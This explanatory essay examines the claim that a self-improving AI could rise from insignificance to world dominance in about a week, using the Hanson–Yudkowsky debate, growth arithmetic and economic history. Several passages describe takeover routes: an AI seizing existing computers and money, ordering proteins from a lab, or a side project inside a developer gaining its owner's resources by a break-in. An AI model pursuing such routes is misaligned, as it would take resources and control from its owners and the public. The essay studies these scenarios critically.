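# Could a self-improving AI go from unimportant to world-dominant in about a week? The claim and the growth-rate evidence

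## The claim, its terms and its history

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems become good enough at designing AI systems that each improvement helps produce the next, until machines far exceed human abilities. Among people who expect such an event, estimates of how long it would take range from hours to decades. The one-week claim, near the fast end of that range, is that a single AI project, too small to matter to anyone else, could within about a week become strong enough to take over the world. The economist Robin Hanson worded the claim this way in December 2008, while arguing against it, and guessed that it meant growth of more than twenty factors of ten. He was summarising the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, who did not accept Hanson's figure.

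The claim is about both speed and concentration in one project, so someone can reject it and still expect AI to change the world quickly. Hanson, for example, thinks machine intelligence could greatly speed up the growth of the whole world economy.

### Terms, and three kinds of growth

The claim is about a seed AI, an AI system that starts with modest abilities but can improve its own design. It would go through recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. The term covers loops of any speed. For example, programmers who use an AI model to write part of the software that trains its successor have a loop of this kind, and each cycle may take months.

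Foom, or a local explosion, is the much more specific idea that one AI project suddenly rises past the rest of the world combined, in days to weeks. "Local" matters as much as speed, because if every laboratory improved equally fast, the world would change very fast but no single project would end up on top. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the related term "takeoff" as the passage of an AI from some threshold, often human-level ability, to a level at which it could control the fate of civilisation. A "hard" takeoff is a fast one, and a "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades.

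An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so twenty of them make 10^20, a one followed by twenty zeros. A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude, so the full rise of twenty orders of magnitude takes about 66 doublings.

Suppose three quantities all start at 1. The first grows linearly, adding 1 every day. The second grows exponentially, doubling every day. The third grows super-exponentially, which means that its percentage growth rate keeps rising. Its first doubling takes a day, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a week the three quantities are 8, 128 and roughly 2,800. After nine days they are 10, 512 and nearly four million. On the tenth day the super-exponential quantity passes 10^20 after about 45 more doublings, and by then each doubling takes about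 a minute and a half. The exponential quantity takes 66 days to reach 10^20, and the linear one takes far longer than the age of the universe.

If x is the quantity and t is time, linear growth is dx/dt = c and exponential growth is dx/dt = kx. A common form of super-exponential growth is dx/dt = kx^(1+a), with a above zero (in the example, a is about 0.15). A quantity that follows this last equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which is why mathematicians call such growth singular. Nothing physical follows the curve to its end, but a quantity on such a curve can grow slowly for most of its history and then do nearly all of its growing in the final stretch. People have this shape in mind when they imagine an AI going from negligible to dominant in days.

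### From Good's feedback loop to Yudkowsky's foom

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described a loop of self-improvement in 1965. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their blog posts and a transcript of a later in-person debate, includes Yudkowsky's retelling of the idea. If people could build an AI smarter than themselves, it would also be better than people at designing AI. It would build something smarter still, or reprogram parts of itself, and the result could do the same again. Good called the process an "intelligence explosion" and its product "ultraintelligence". In this form the argument has no time scale, so an explosion that took forty years would be consistent with it.

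Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a reason to expect a rapid rise. In a post of June 2008 he separated the process that does the improving from the things it improves. Cats do not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and science has so far hardly altered the human brains that produce it. He argued that nearly all past progress came from an optimiser that ran at a roughly constant rate, while its accumulated products made further ones easier to find. In his view, an AI that understood and rewrote its own code would break this pattern, because the optimiser itself would improve.

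Yudkowsky illustrated this with a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so that its position grows linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the growth is exponential. If progress is already exponential under a fixed research effort (dx/dt = kx), and an AI's research effort then grows in proportion to its own capability x, the equation becomes dx/dt = kx^2, whose solution reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky's claim was qualitative. He argued that for an AI that feeds its ideas back into itself, any reasonable curve that fits the past is either flat, if the AI is below some threshold of ability, or explosive, if it is above.

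Hanson replied that anyone can get growth to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, he wrote, dozens of factors evolve together, with several such loops among them, and the total usually just grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff*, from the same year, also argued that recursion amplifies small irregularities, so a smooth and gradual ascent would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The process fizzles out if the law is too strong and explodes if it is too weak. He called the gap between these outcomes a "keyhole" that a system is unlikely to pass through. One reader answered in the comments that if the trajectory is so sensitive, one should conclude "I don't know what will happen", and that someone who cannot make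 quantitative predictions cannot allow an hour or a day while excluding six months. Another thought a lower bound on the growth curve might be enough to establish foom without a precise forecast. The first reader's objection seems right about the week, because sensitivity to small differences is a reason to spread probability over many durations. A lower bound would need numbers that nobody in the exchange supplied.

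Yudkowsky came closest to supporting the figure of a week in a post of 11 December 2008. A processor core running at two billion cycles per second performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. On a logarithmic scale starting at one operation, the range from a week to a century is narrow, so it would be something of a coincidence if the speed of a self-improving AI fell inside it. This is a fair warning against assuming that machines will progress at a pace convenient for people. It is much weaker as evidence for a week, because it assumes that the number of processor operations sets the pace. If experiments, training runs or factories set the pace instead, the natural unit is how long those take, and days and months no longer look arbitrary.

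### The debate, and where the twenty orders of magnitude come from

Hanson opened the main exchange in November 2008 with a thought experiment about UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to improve the tools repeatedly, keeping the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and then why a small team with an AI should be any more believable.

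A month later, in a post titled "What Core Argument?", Hanson restated Yudkowsky's position that someone may find a design for a seed AI that lets a single AI grow "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson guessed that this meant "over twenty orders of magnitude growth in its capability, or sixty doublings", though sixty doublings is about eighteen orders of magnitude. Hanson, a critic of the position, was the first in the debate to give the figure.

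Yudkowsky objected in the comments that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the tail end, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology (the ability to build machines molecule by molecule). In his own sketch, it would take some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and then by some more.

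Hanson then explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, or ten orders of magnitude, so anything able to take it over must have about that much more capacity than one human. The AI presumably starts out far less capable than a human, though he did not say by how much. For its growth to total twenty orders of magnitude, it must start at about one ten-billionth of a person's capacity. An AI that started level with one person would need to grow by only ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings.

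Half of the figure depends on an unstated starting point, and all of it uses a scale of economic capacity, which does not match Yudkowsky's scale of improvement in thinking. It is best to treat twenty orders of magnitude as a size to test, because neither man derived it from a model of AI and the man whose view it was meant to describe thought it was wrong.

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", for his scenario, in which a small team combines published research with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The motion was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of their world than the first movers in farming and industry did, and it specified no duration. Hanson told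 the audience that the dispute was more about how local change would be at the start than about how fast it might eventually become. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided, and Hanson remarked that such a result probably showed little.

### Bostrom's categories, and whose words are whose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He classed a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He measured takeoff from a human baseline, the intellectual ability of a representative adult with today's information sources and tools. As the system improves, it passes a crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement, and then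 a civilisation baseline, at which it equals the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and thought that a single project could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else as a result.

This does not support the one-week claim, because "fast or moderate" covers everything from minutes to years. A week is at the outer edge of his fast category, and "a few weeks" falls in the gap between days and months. He also starts from a system that already matches a human adult, whereas Hanson's starting point is far below that level.

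Hanson returned to the scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this version, a small team finds a powerful innovation in AI design, keeps it secret, and uses it to find others, until its AI is better than the rest of the world put together at some mixture of innovation and theft. An AI that seizes existing computers and money does not have to produce them, so part of its growth could be a transfer from their previous owners.

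The wordings differ more than later discussions of foom tend to suggest.

| Date | Whose words | From what to what | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2008 | Hanson, summarising Yudkowsky | less than human intelligence to able to take over the world | a few days |
| Dec 2008 | Yudkowsky | a local rise to far smarter than anything else around | hours or weeks, as against years or decades |
| Dec 2008 | Hanson, summarising Yudkowsky | unimportant to strong enough to take over the world | roughly a week |
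| Dec 2008 | Yudkowsky | a vast increase once strong self-improvement begins | two years would be enough for his argument |
| 2011 | Hanson | hardly any knowledge to taking over the world | a few weeks |
| 2013 | Hanson, summarising Yudkowsky | a cheap, unnoticed project to able to take over the world | a short time, for example a weekend |
| 2014 | Bostrom | human baseline to superintelligence | minutes to days if fast, months or years if moderate |
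| 2016 | Hanson | resources tiny on a global scale to more powerful than the rest of the world economy | days to months |

Yudkowsky's range of hours to weeks already included a week, but Hanson measured from an earlier point. Yudkowsky started counting when an AI reaches a critical point, which may come after years as an unremarkable research project, whereas Hanson's week has to cover the AI's entire rise from insignificance. Scott Alexander likewise observed in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, that the process Yudkowsky described could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

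### What the two probabilities were about

Accounts of the debate often cite one probability for Hanson and another for Yudkowsky. Both come from a post that Hanson wrote on 18 November 2008. He estimated a less than 1% chance that "a single hand-coded version" of machine intelligence would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

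The second number is therefore Hanson's interpretation of Yudkowsky's view. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their book, leaves out the "seems" and reports the number as Yudkowsky's own estimate. It may well be too low, since Yudkowsky said at Jane Street that he saw very strong reason to believe in a localised explosion, which suggests a probability higher than 11%.

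The event as defined also doesn't have to happen within a week, so a rise over several months that took everyone by surprise might well qualify. Because the one-week claim is a narrower version of the same event, Hanson's figure caps the probability he could have given it at somewhere below 1%. Yudkowsky's figure sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on his probability for the one-week claim, since someone can be confident of a sudden rise and still doubt that it would happen within seven days.

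The term "hand-coded" excludes brain emulation, a computer model of a scanned human brain, which was the alternative both men had in mind. Hanson thought emulation was more likely to succeed first, and he admitted at Jane Street that it could produce a sudden local jump. An emulation is useless until it fully works, at which point it is as capable as a person. If computing were cheap when a team got its model right, the team could run a great many copies at once. Hanson considered this fairly unlikely, but his 1% did not cover it. Neither category describes today's leading AI systems very well, since engineers train them on data and write only a small part of their behaviour by hand.

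### Who needs a week today

Few people now defend the one-week version. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a literal overnight foom as an early concern that few people today find plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. It says a feedback loop could instead play out over months. This is one organisation's impression of opinion, not a survey, but it is telling because 80,000 Hours considers the loop itself real and alarming.

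The broader case for worry about AI does not depend on a one-week rise either. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that his core argument would carry the same weight if the foom lasted two years. The narrower conclusion that nobody outside the project could notice, copy or stop what was happening does depend on a very short time. When a member of the Jane Street audience asked whether a faster rise makes it more likely that one project pulls ahead alone, both debaters agreed that it does, if all other speeds stay the same. Hanson added the qualification that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. What matters is a project's speed relative to everyone else's, so a week-long rise would give it a larger lead in a slow world than in a world full of rapidly improving AI systems.

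### The five premises

A seed AI could go from unimportant to world-dominant in about a week only if five things were true of the same project at the same time. If one of them fails, a weaker claim may still be true. For example, without a lasting lead for one project, growth could still be very fast but shared across the world.

1. There is enough headroom, meaning that capability can rise by something like twenty orders of magnitude, or at least ten if the AI starts level with one person, before it meets a physical or practical limit.
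2. Returns accelerate. A modest project starts at something like the ordinary pace of research, and a week has room for all the doublings only if they come one every two or three hours on average. Each gain therefore has to bring the next one sooner, by enough to outweigh the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find.
3. The improvement cycle is short enough. If it takes a month to train and test a new version, the week is over before the loop has gone round once.
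4. Others cannot close the lead. Rival laboratories, and a world economy that uses AI systems of its own, must fail to copy, buy or rediscover what the project has found.
5. Capability turns into control within the same days. Yudkowsky's example at Jane Street was an AI that works out how proteins fold and emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, which sends the finished proteins back within 72 hours. One such delivery takes up three of the seven days.

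## How fast twenty orders of magnitude in a week would be

Growing by twenty orders of magnitude takes about 66.4 doublings (20 divided by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2). Fitting these into a week's 168 hours means doubling about every 2.5 hours. At that steady rate, a quantity grows about 32% an hour and becomes about 720 times larger each day.

For growth of N orders of magnitude in time T, the average doubling time is 0.301 × T / N. The table also covers a month, which is closer to the time scale 80,000 Hours discusses, and a year.

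| Time allowed | Twenty orders (66.4 doublings) | Ten orders (33.2 doublings) | Three orders (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 17 hours |
| 30 days | 11 hours | 22 hours | 3 days |
| One year | 5.5 days | 11 days | 37 days |

Reducing the growth from twenty orders of magnitude to ten only doubles the time available for each doubling, while allowing a year instead of a week multiplies it by 52. The one-week limit therefore accounts for most of the difficulty. Even three orders of magnitude in a week would require a doubling every 17 hours. By comparison, the world economy takes about fifteen years to double, according to a passage by Hanson quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*.

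These are averages, and a self-improving AI might start slowly and speed up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first can take about 17 hours. In that case, the first ten orders of magnitude take six days and nineteen hours, and the other ten take about five hours. Stronger acceleration allows a slower start, but only up to a point. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the first can take three and a half days, but the 51st has to take less than one cycle of a processor running at two billion cycles per second. So the AI's first doubling, from its modest starting level, realistically has to happen within a few days at most.

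One turn of the self-improvement loop can bring more or less than one doubling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the doubling time as the length of one turn divided by the number of doublings per turn. A team that needs a day to build and test each version gets seven turns in the week, so each turn has to multiply the AI's capability by about 720. With hourly turns, a gain of 32% per turn would be enough.

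### What is supposed to grow

Hanson's figure was for growth in "capability", and the size of the claim depends a lot on what that word means. It could mean the money and other resources a project controls, its effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency), its research output, or its ability to reach goals.

Money is the easiest to count, and it is close to what Hanson had in mind. Suppose the seed AI starts on a computer worth $10,000 and ends up with resources equal to a year of world output. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 projects output of about $126 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. That is 12.6 billion times the price of the computer, or 10.1 orders of magnitude. Growing that much in a week takes about 34 doublings, or one every five hours. The comparison is a bit loose, because $10,000 is the price of a machine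 that lasts for years and $126 trillion is one year's production. Spreading the price over four years adds two doublings. Measuring world output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries, adds less than one.

No real AI project could grow by twenty orders of magnitude on this scale before it reached the size of the world economy, because it would have to start with a yearly budget of about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Spending is a firmer starting point than the value of a project's output. An expensive prototype may produce almost nothing of value, which would leave more room for growth, but "almost nothing" has no lower limit on a logarithmic scale. An AI that produces a millionth of a dollar of value in a year and one that produces a billionth are equally useless, yet they differ by three orders of magnitude.

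A leading AI developer starts much closer to world output. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the company's finances. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, puts its expected revenue at about $35 billion, which implies spending of roughly $80 billion. World output is about 1,600 times that, a gap of 3.2 orders of magnitude. The figures are unverified, but an error of a factor of two would change the gap by only one doubling.

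Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published its accounts to sell shares, so its figures are firmer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. This implies costs of about $17 billion, or $34 billion over a year at the same rate. Only part of that money goes into improving AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of computing costs in that half-year went to training, research and internal use, or about $12 billion a year. If this spending drives the self-improvement loop, the gap is four orders of magnitude.

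The gap is also shrinking as developers grow. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on computing and $262 billion on other things from 2026 to 2030. That averages about $224 billion a year.

| Starting point | Amount | Orders of magnitude to 2026 world output | Doublings | Time per doubling, if it takes a week |
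|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single computer | $10,000 | 10.1 | 34 | 5 hours |
| Anthropic's computing for research and internal use | about $12 billion a year | 4.0 | 13 | 13 hours |
| Anthropic's operating costs | about $34 billion a year | 3.6 | 12 | 14 hours |
| OpenAI's spending in 2026 | about $80 billion a year | 3.2 | 11 | 16 hours |
| OpenAI's planned average, 2026–2030 | about $224 billion a year | 2.8 | 9 | 18 hours |

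Starting from a large developer makes the required growth slower, but a company that spends $80 billion a year is already important, and governments, investors and rivals already watch it. A defender who picks this starting point therefore gives up the claim that the project begins too small to matter to anyone else.

The seed AI could start as a neglected side project inside a large developer and gain control of its owner's resources early in the week. That alone would be a gain of nearly seven orders of magnitude, from $10,000 to $80 billion. I think this is the most plausible route to a very fast rise measured in money, though the AI would need either the company's permission or a successful break-in.

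Effective compute is a better measure of how much thinking an AI project can do. Doubling the number of chips doubles it, and so does software that needs half as much computing for the same result. If hardware stays fixed for the week, software would have to become 10^20 times as efficient to produce twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Several recent models of self-improvement use efficiency because it avoids having to quantify intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says these models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, and warns that even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and it isn't clear how far extra computing helps on tasks without such a check.

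Research output needs a different measure, such as how long human researchers would have taken to make the same progress. To fit a century of human progress into a week, an AI project would have to work at about 5,200 times the human pace, which is less than four orders of magnitude faster. At 10^20 times the human pace, a week's progress would take human researchers more than a hundred million times the age of the universe. Doubling research labour also less than doubles output, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If output rose only with the square root of labour, 66 doublings of labour would produce 33 doublings of output.

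People worried about a takeover care most about the ability to reach goals, which is also the hardest to measure. Suppose a project's chance of achieving something goes from one in a thousand to 999 in a thousand. The probability rises by about three orders of magnitude and can't go much further, because probabilities stop at 100%. But the odds rise by about six orders of magnitude, from roughly 1,000 to 1 against to roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour.

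### Why intelligence has no agreed scale

Researchers disagree about what a number for intelligence should measure. Benchmarks record what share of a set of tasks an AI system can complete, but someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each kind counts. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. On his view, a system that needs a million examples to learn a game is less intelligent than one that needs ten, even if both eventually play equally well.

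Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they could still disagree about how far apart the systems are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how their games will go. Leaving draws aside, a player rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of winning.

Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year and plays against its original version. After four years it is 400 points ahead and its odds of winning are 10 to 1. After eight years they are 100 to 1, and after twelve years 1,000 to 1. Its rating has grown linearly, while its odds have grown exponentially. Its share of games won has risen from 50% to 91%, then to 99% and 99.9%, so by that measure progress has almost stopped. Real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, but the paper objects to claims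 that AI has therefore made only linear progress in chess, since the odds are just as natural a measure.

An Elo rating has no meaningful doubling time, because the zero of the scale is a convention, as with temperature in Celsius. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. The odds of winning do have a doubling time, and twenty orders of magnitude in odds would be a lead of 8,000 Elo points. The gap between a novice and the world champion is somewhat over 2,000 points. Nobody knows what the equivalent of 8,000 points would be for general intelligence, or whether there is one.

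Reliability has a similar problem. If an AI goes from failing at one task in a hundred to one in a million, the average number of tasks between failures grows by four orders of magnitude, but its success rate rises by less than one percentage point. If it never failed, the number of tasks between failures would be infinite, and its success rate would be 100%, up from 99%.

People who measure a quantity directly and people who measure its logarithm can agree on whether its growth is singular, because if the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. But this can't settle whether the rise takes a week, because a curve that reaches infinity in forty years is singular too. The time between two milestones is more useful, because it is the same on any scale of intelligence. For example, an AI might match a good human researcher on Monday and be able to do more research than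 everyone else combined by the following Monday. A defender can therefore state the claim as the time between two such milestones, without using orders of magnitude.

### Which versions growth rates can test

Past growth rates are direct evidence about versions of the claim that concern money, production or computing power, because people have long measured these in fairly stable units. They are also some evidence about research output, if it is always compared with the same human pace. They are poor evidence about intelligence, because the same events may look like vast growth on one scale and modest growth on another. The lack of any precedent for such fast growth is therefore not enough to rule out a vast rise in intelligence, and an exponential curve on one measure gives the claim little support if another reasonable measure of the same systems shows a straight line. The milestone version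 has no growth rate to test, but the computers, experiments and factories needed to get from one milestone to the next have growth rates that can be tested.

Dominance might also need far less growth than Hanson's figure. For example, if controlling a tenth of world output were enough, a project that began with OpenAI's budget would need to grow by 2.2 orders of magnitude, or about seven doublings, one a day for a week. An AI with a decisive new weapon, or one that could break into most of the world's computers, might need an even smaller share. Seven doublings in a week would still be extraordinary, but evidence that rules out growth of twenty orders of magnitude doesn't necessarily rule them out.

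## What past accelerations of economic growth suggest

The world economy's growth has sped up dramatically at least twice, when people took up farming and when they industrialised. Extrapolating from the earlier growth rate would have been badly wrong both times, so today's doubling time of about fifteen years may not be a safe guide either. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, asked whether the past accelerations follow a pattern and how fast the economy would grow if that pattern continued. He revised the paper several times and its figures changed, so those below come from the May 2000 version unless another date is given.

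### Hanson's growth modes

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so Hanson started from a series in which the economic historian Brad De Long estimated past production from population estimates. Most people lived close to subsistence until the last couple of centuries, so population is a fair guide to output. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The whole series has 54 points.

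Hanson fitted two kinds of curve to the growth data. The first is a sum of four exponentials, in which a fast-growing term is negligible at first and later outweighs the rest. The second combines three exponentials using the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. If two modes would produce x and y, the total is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is a plain sum when a is 1. The economy switches to the faster mode abruptly when a is large and very gradually when a is near zero. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the move from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson interpreted this to mean that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

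| Mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Doubling time, CES | Speed-up over the mode before, CES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The first row gives the doubling time of the largest animal brains over the last 550 million years. Hanson included it for reference and acknowledged that brain size is not production. The 58-year mode has no obvious meaning, and seems to be included only so that a plain sum of the modes can accelerate gradually enough to match the Industrial Revolution.

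Hanson estimated the next mode's doubling time by assuming that the speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by the three CES ratios gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The sum of exponentials gave 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for CES, so the precision comes from the choice of curve.

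Hanson preferred the CES curve, but recent growth has been slower than it implies. On that curve, the modern doubling time of fifteen years is still falling towards 6.3 years. Industry's contribution overtakes that of the older modes in 2020, when the formula implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts world output in 2019 at twice its level in 2000, a doubling time of 19 years. Hanson's own earlier check also counted against CES. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. When he fitted both curves only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth for the century and CES predicted 22-fold.

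Hanson's published estimates of the economy's next doubling time have varied a lot. He announced the first in a June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. The abstract of the paper's December 2000 version gives a shorter doubling time than the May version. In 2008 he retold the argument for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. His latest estimate comes from a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes.

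| Date | Current doubling time used | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 15 years | one month to four years |
| May 2000, sum of exponentials | 15 years | about three weeks to four years |
| May 2000, CES | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | not given in the abstract | "measured in days, not years" |
| 2008 | 15 years | a week to a month |
| 2023 | 15 years | every few months or faster |

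Hanson's 2008 range doesn't follow from the numbers printed beside it. He wrote that farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry 60 times as fast as farming. Dividing the fifteen-year doubling time by those ratios gives three weeks and three months, which is consistent with the "few months or faster" of 2023. Starting from the CES figure of 6.3 years instead gives roughly one to five and a half weeks, so he may have carried that figure over.

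Hanson thought the most likely trigger was machines that can do most human mental work, whether or not they are smarter than people. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and factories could produce machine workers much faster than families raise and educate children. He expected much less from nanotechnology, which is central to Yudkowsky's scenario, because he thought it would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of the US economy.

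### A week for one doubling, or for all of them

In the 2008 article, Hanson also mentioned people who imagine a single machine going through a whole series of innovations "unnoticed, within a week", and then taking over the world. He thought such scenarios unlikely any time soon. In his own forecast, one doubling takes a week, while the one-week claim requires all 66 doublings in that time.

If the whole world economy doubled every week, the fast end of Hanson's 2008 range, it would take about 33 weeks to grow by ten orders of magnitude and about 66 weeks to grow by twenty. If it doubled every three months, growing by twenty orders of magnitude would take more than sixteen years. Growth of the whole economy also would not by itself give any one project a larger share of it.

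Hanson suggested, however, that a faster mode may exist in a small part of the economy long before it affects the total. He gave the example of science, where the number of journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, a time when world output took around a century to double. If a single project began with a ten-billionth of world output and doubled its output every week, it would need about 33 weeks to match the rest of the world. Rivals and governments would have months in which they might notice it.

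The one-week claim requires a doubling every 2.5 hours, about 52,000 times as fast as the world economy doubles now. Earlier accelerations were 60- to 250-fold. However, two successive accelerations of about 230-fold would be enough, and Hanson wrote in 2023 that a second transition might plausibly follow the first within a year or two. His pattern therefore doesn't rule out growth at that rate, but it places that growth after a first transition has already transformed the whole world. A project that joined in then would not surprise a slow-moving economy.

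Even the first transition would take years. In Hanson's 2000 example, a new growth mode, in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks, first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% higher than the year before (for instance, 4.24% instead of 4%). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in all of history up to 2040. In 2008 he thought output might start doubling annually within three years of the first clear sign, then grow a million-fold in the next two years. In 2023 he estimated that the transition would take roughly a decade.

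The amount of growth the one-week claim requires is just as far outside the historical record as the speed. The human population rose from about 10,000 to 4 million during the foraging era, and Roodman's figures for world output rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Together, these increases amount to a little over seven orders of magnitude, or about 24 doublings, in two million years. The full version of the claim requires nearly three times as many doublings, and even the version with ten orders of magnitude requires more growth than humanity has achieved.

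### Smooth acceleration instead of steps

Many researchers see this history as one long acceleration rather than a series of separate modes. The economist Michael Kremer modeled it this way in 1993, using population estimates going back a million years. In his model, more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people as long as most live near subsistence. In the simplest version, the population P follows the same equation Yudkowsky used for a self-improving AI, dP/dt = kP^2. Its solution is the hyperbola P = 1/(k(T − t)), which goes to infinity at date T.

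Extrapolating past accelerations to the date when growth becomes infinite has not been reliable. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to population since the birth of Jesus and predicted, apparently as a joke, an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Hanson's best hyperbola for world output reached infinity in 2004. Kremer and others who followed von Foerster added corrections for the recent slowdown, mostly by letting population approach a limit. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) extended this kind of analysis to economic and financial indices.

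Roodman fitted a curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and the curve reaches infinity in 2047. On this curve, output is $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Output grows about sixty-fold each time the time left before the curve reaches infinity shrinks by a factor of ten.

This curve rises without limit in its final week, so output grows by twenty orders of magnitude within that week. It is the closest thing in economic history to the growth the one-week claim describes, but it gives the claim little support. A week before the end, the world economy would already be about half a million times its 2019 size, after decades of visible acceleration. Output would finish growing by twenty orders of magnitude only about four millionths of a second before the end, when the equation can no longer describe anything real.

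Roodman did not expect infinite output either. He built a model with random shocks, such as plagues and wars, hoping they would make the explosion possible rather than inevitable, and ran thousands of simulated histories. Growth exploded by 3000 BC in one history and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Starting from 2019, though, the fitted model made an eventual explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of sixteen years either side. He took this as a sign that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

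He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and checking whether the next figure was typical of the model's simulated paths. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The last four figures, all since 1990, were unusually low. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break with earlier growth, as Hanson's reading implies, and recent growth has been too slow and steady to fit a smooth acceleration.

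Hanson's case against the hyperbola is weaker than it looks. The hyperbola's average error was 10%, against less than 2% for his own curves, but each of his curves has eight adjustable parameters, compared with two or three for a hyperbola. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considered the smooth reading "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in *A note on historical economic growth*, and thought that better data might show a mixture of the two. He also pointed out that the choice matters less than it seems, since both readings allow for a dramatic acceleration this century. It matters more for the one-week claim. If growth accelerates in steps, the next doubling time has a definite value, even if nobody can estimate it well, while on a smooth curve the doubling time falls continuously through every shorter value.

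### How good the early figures are

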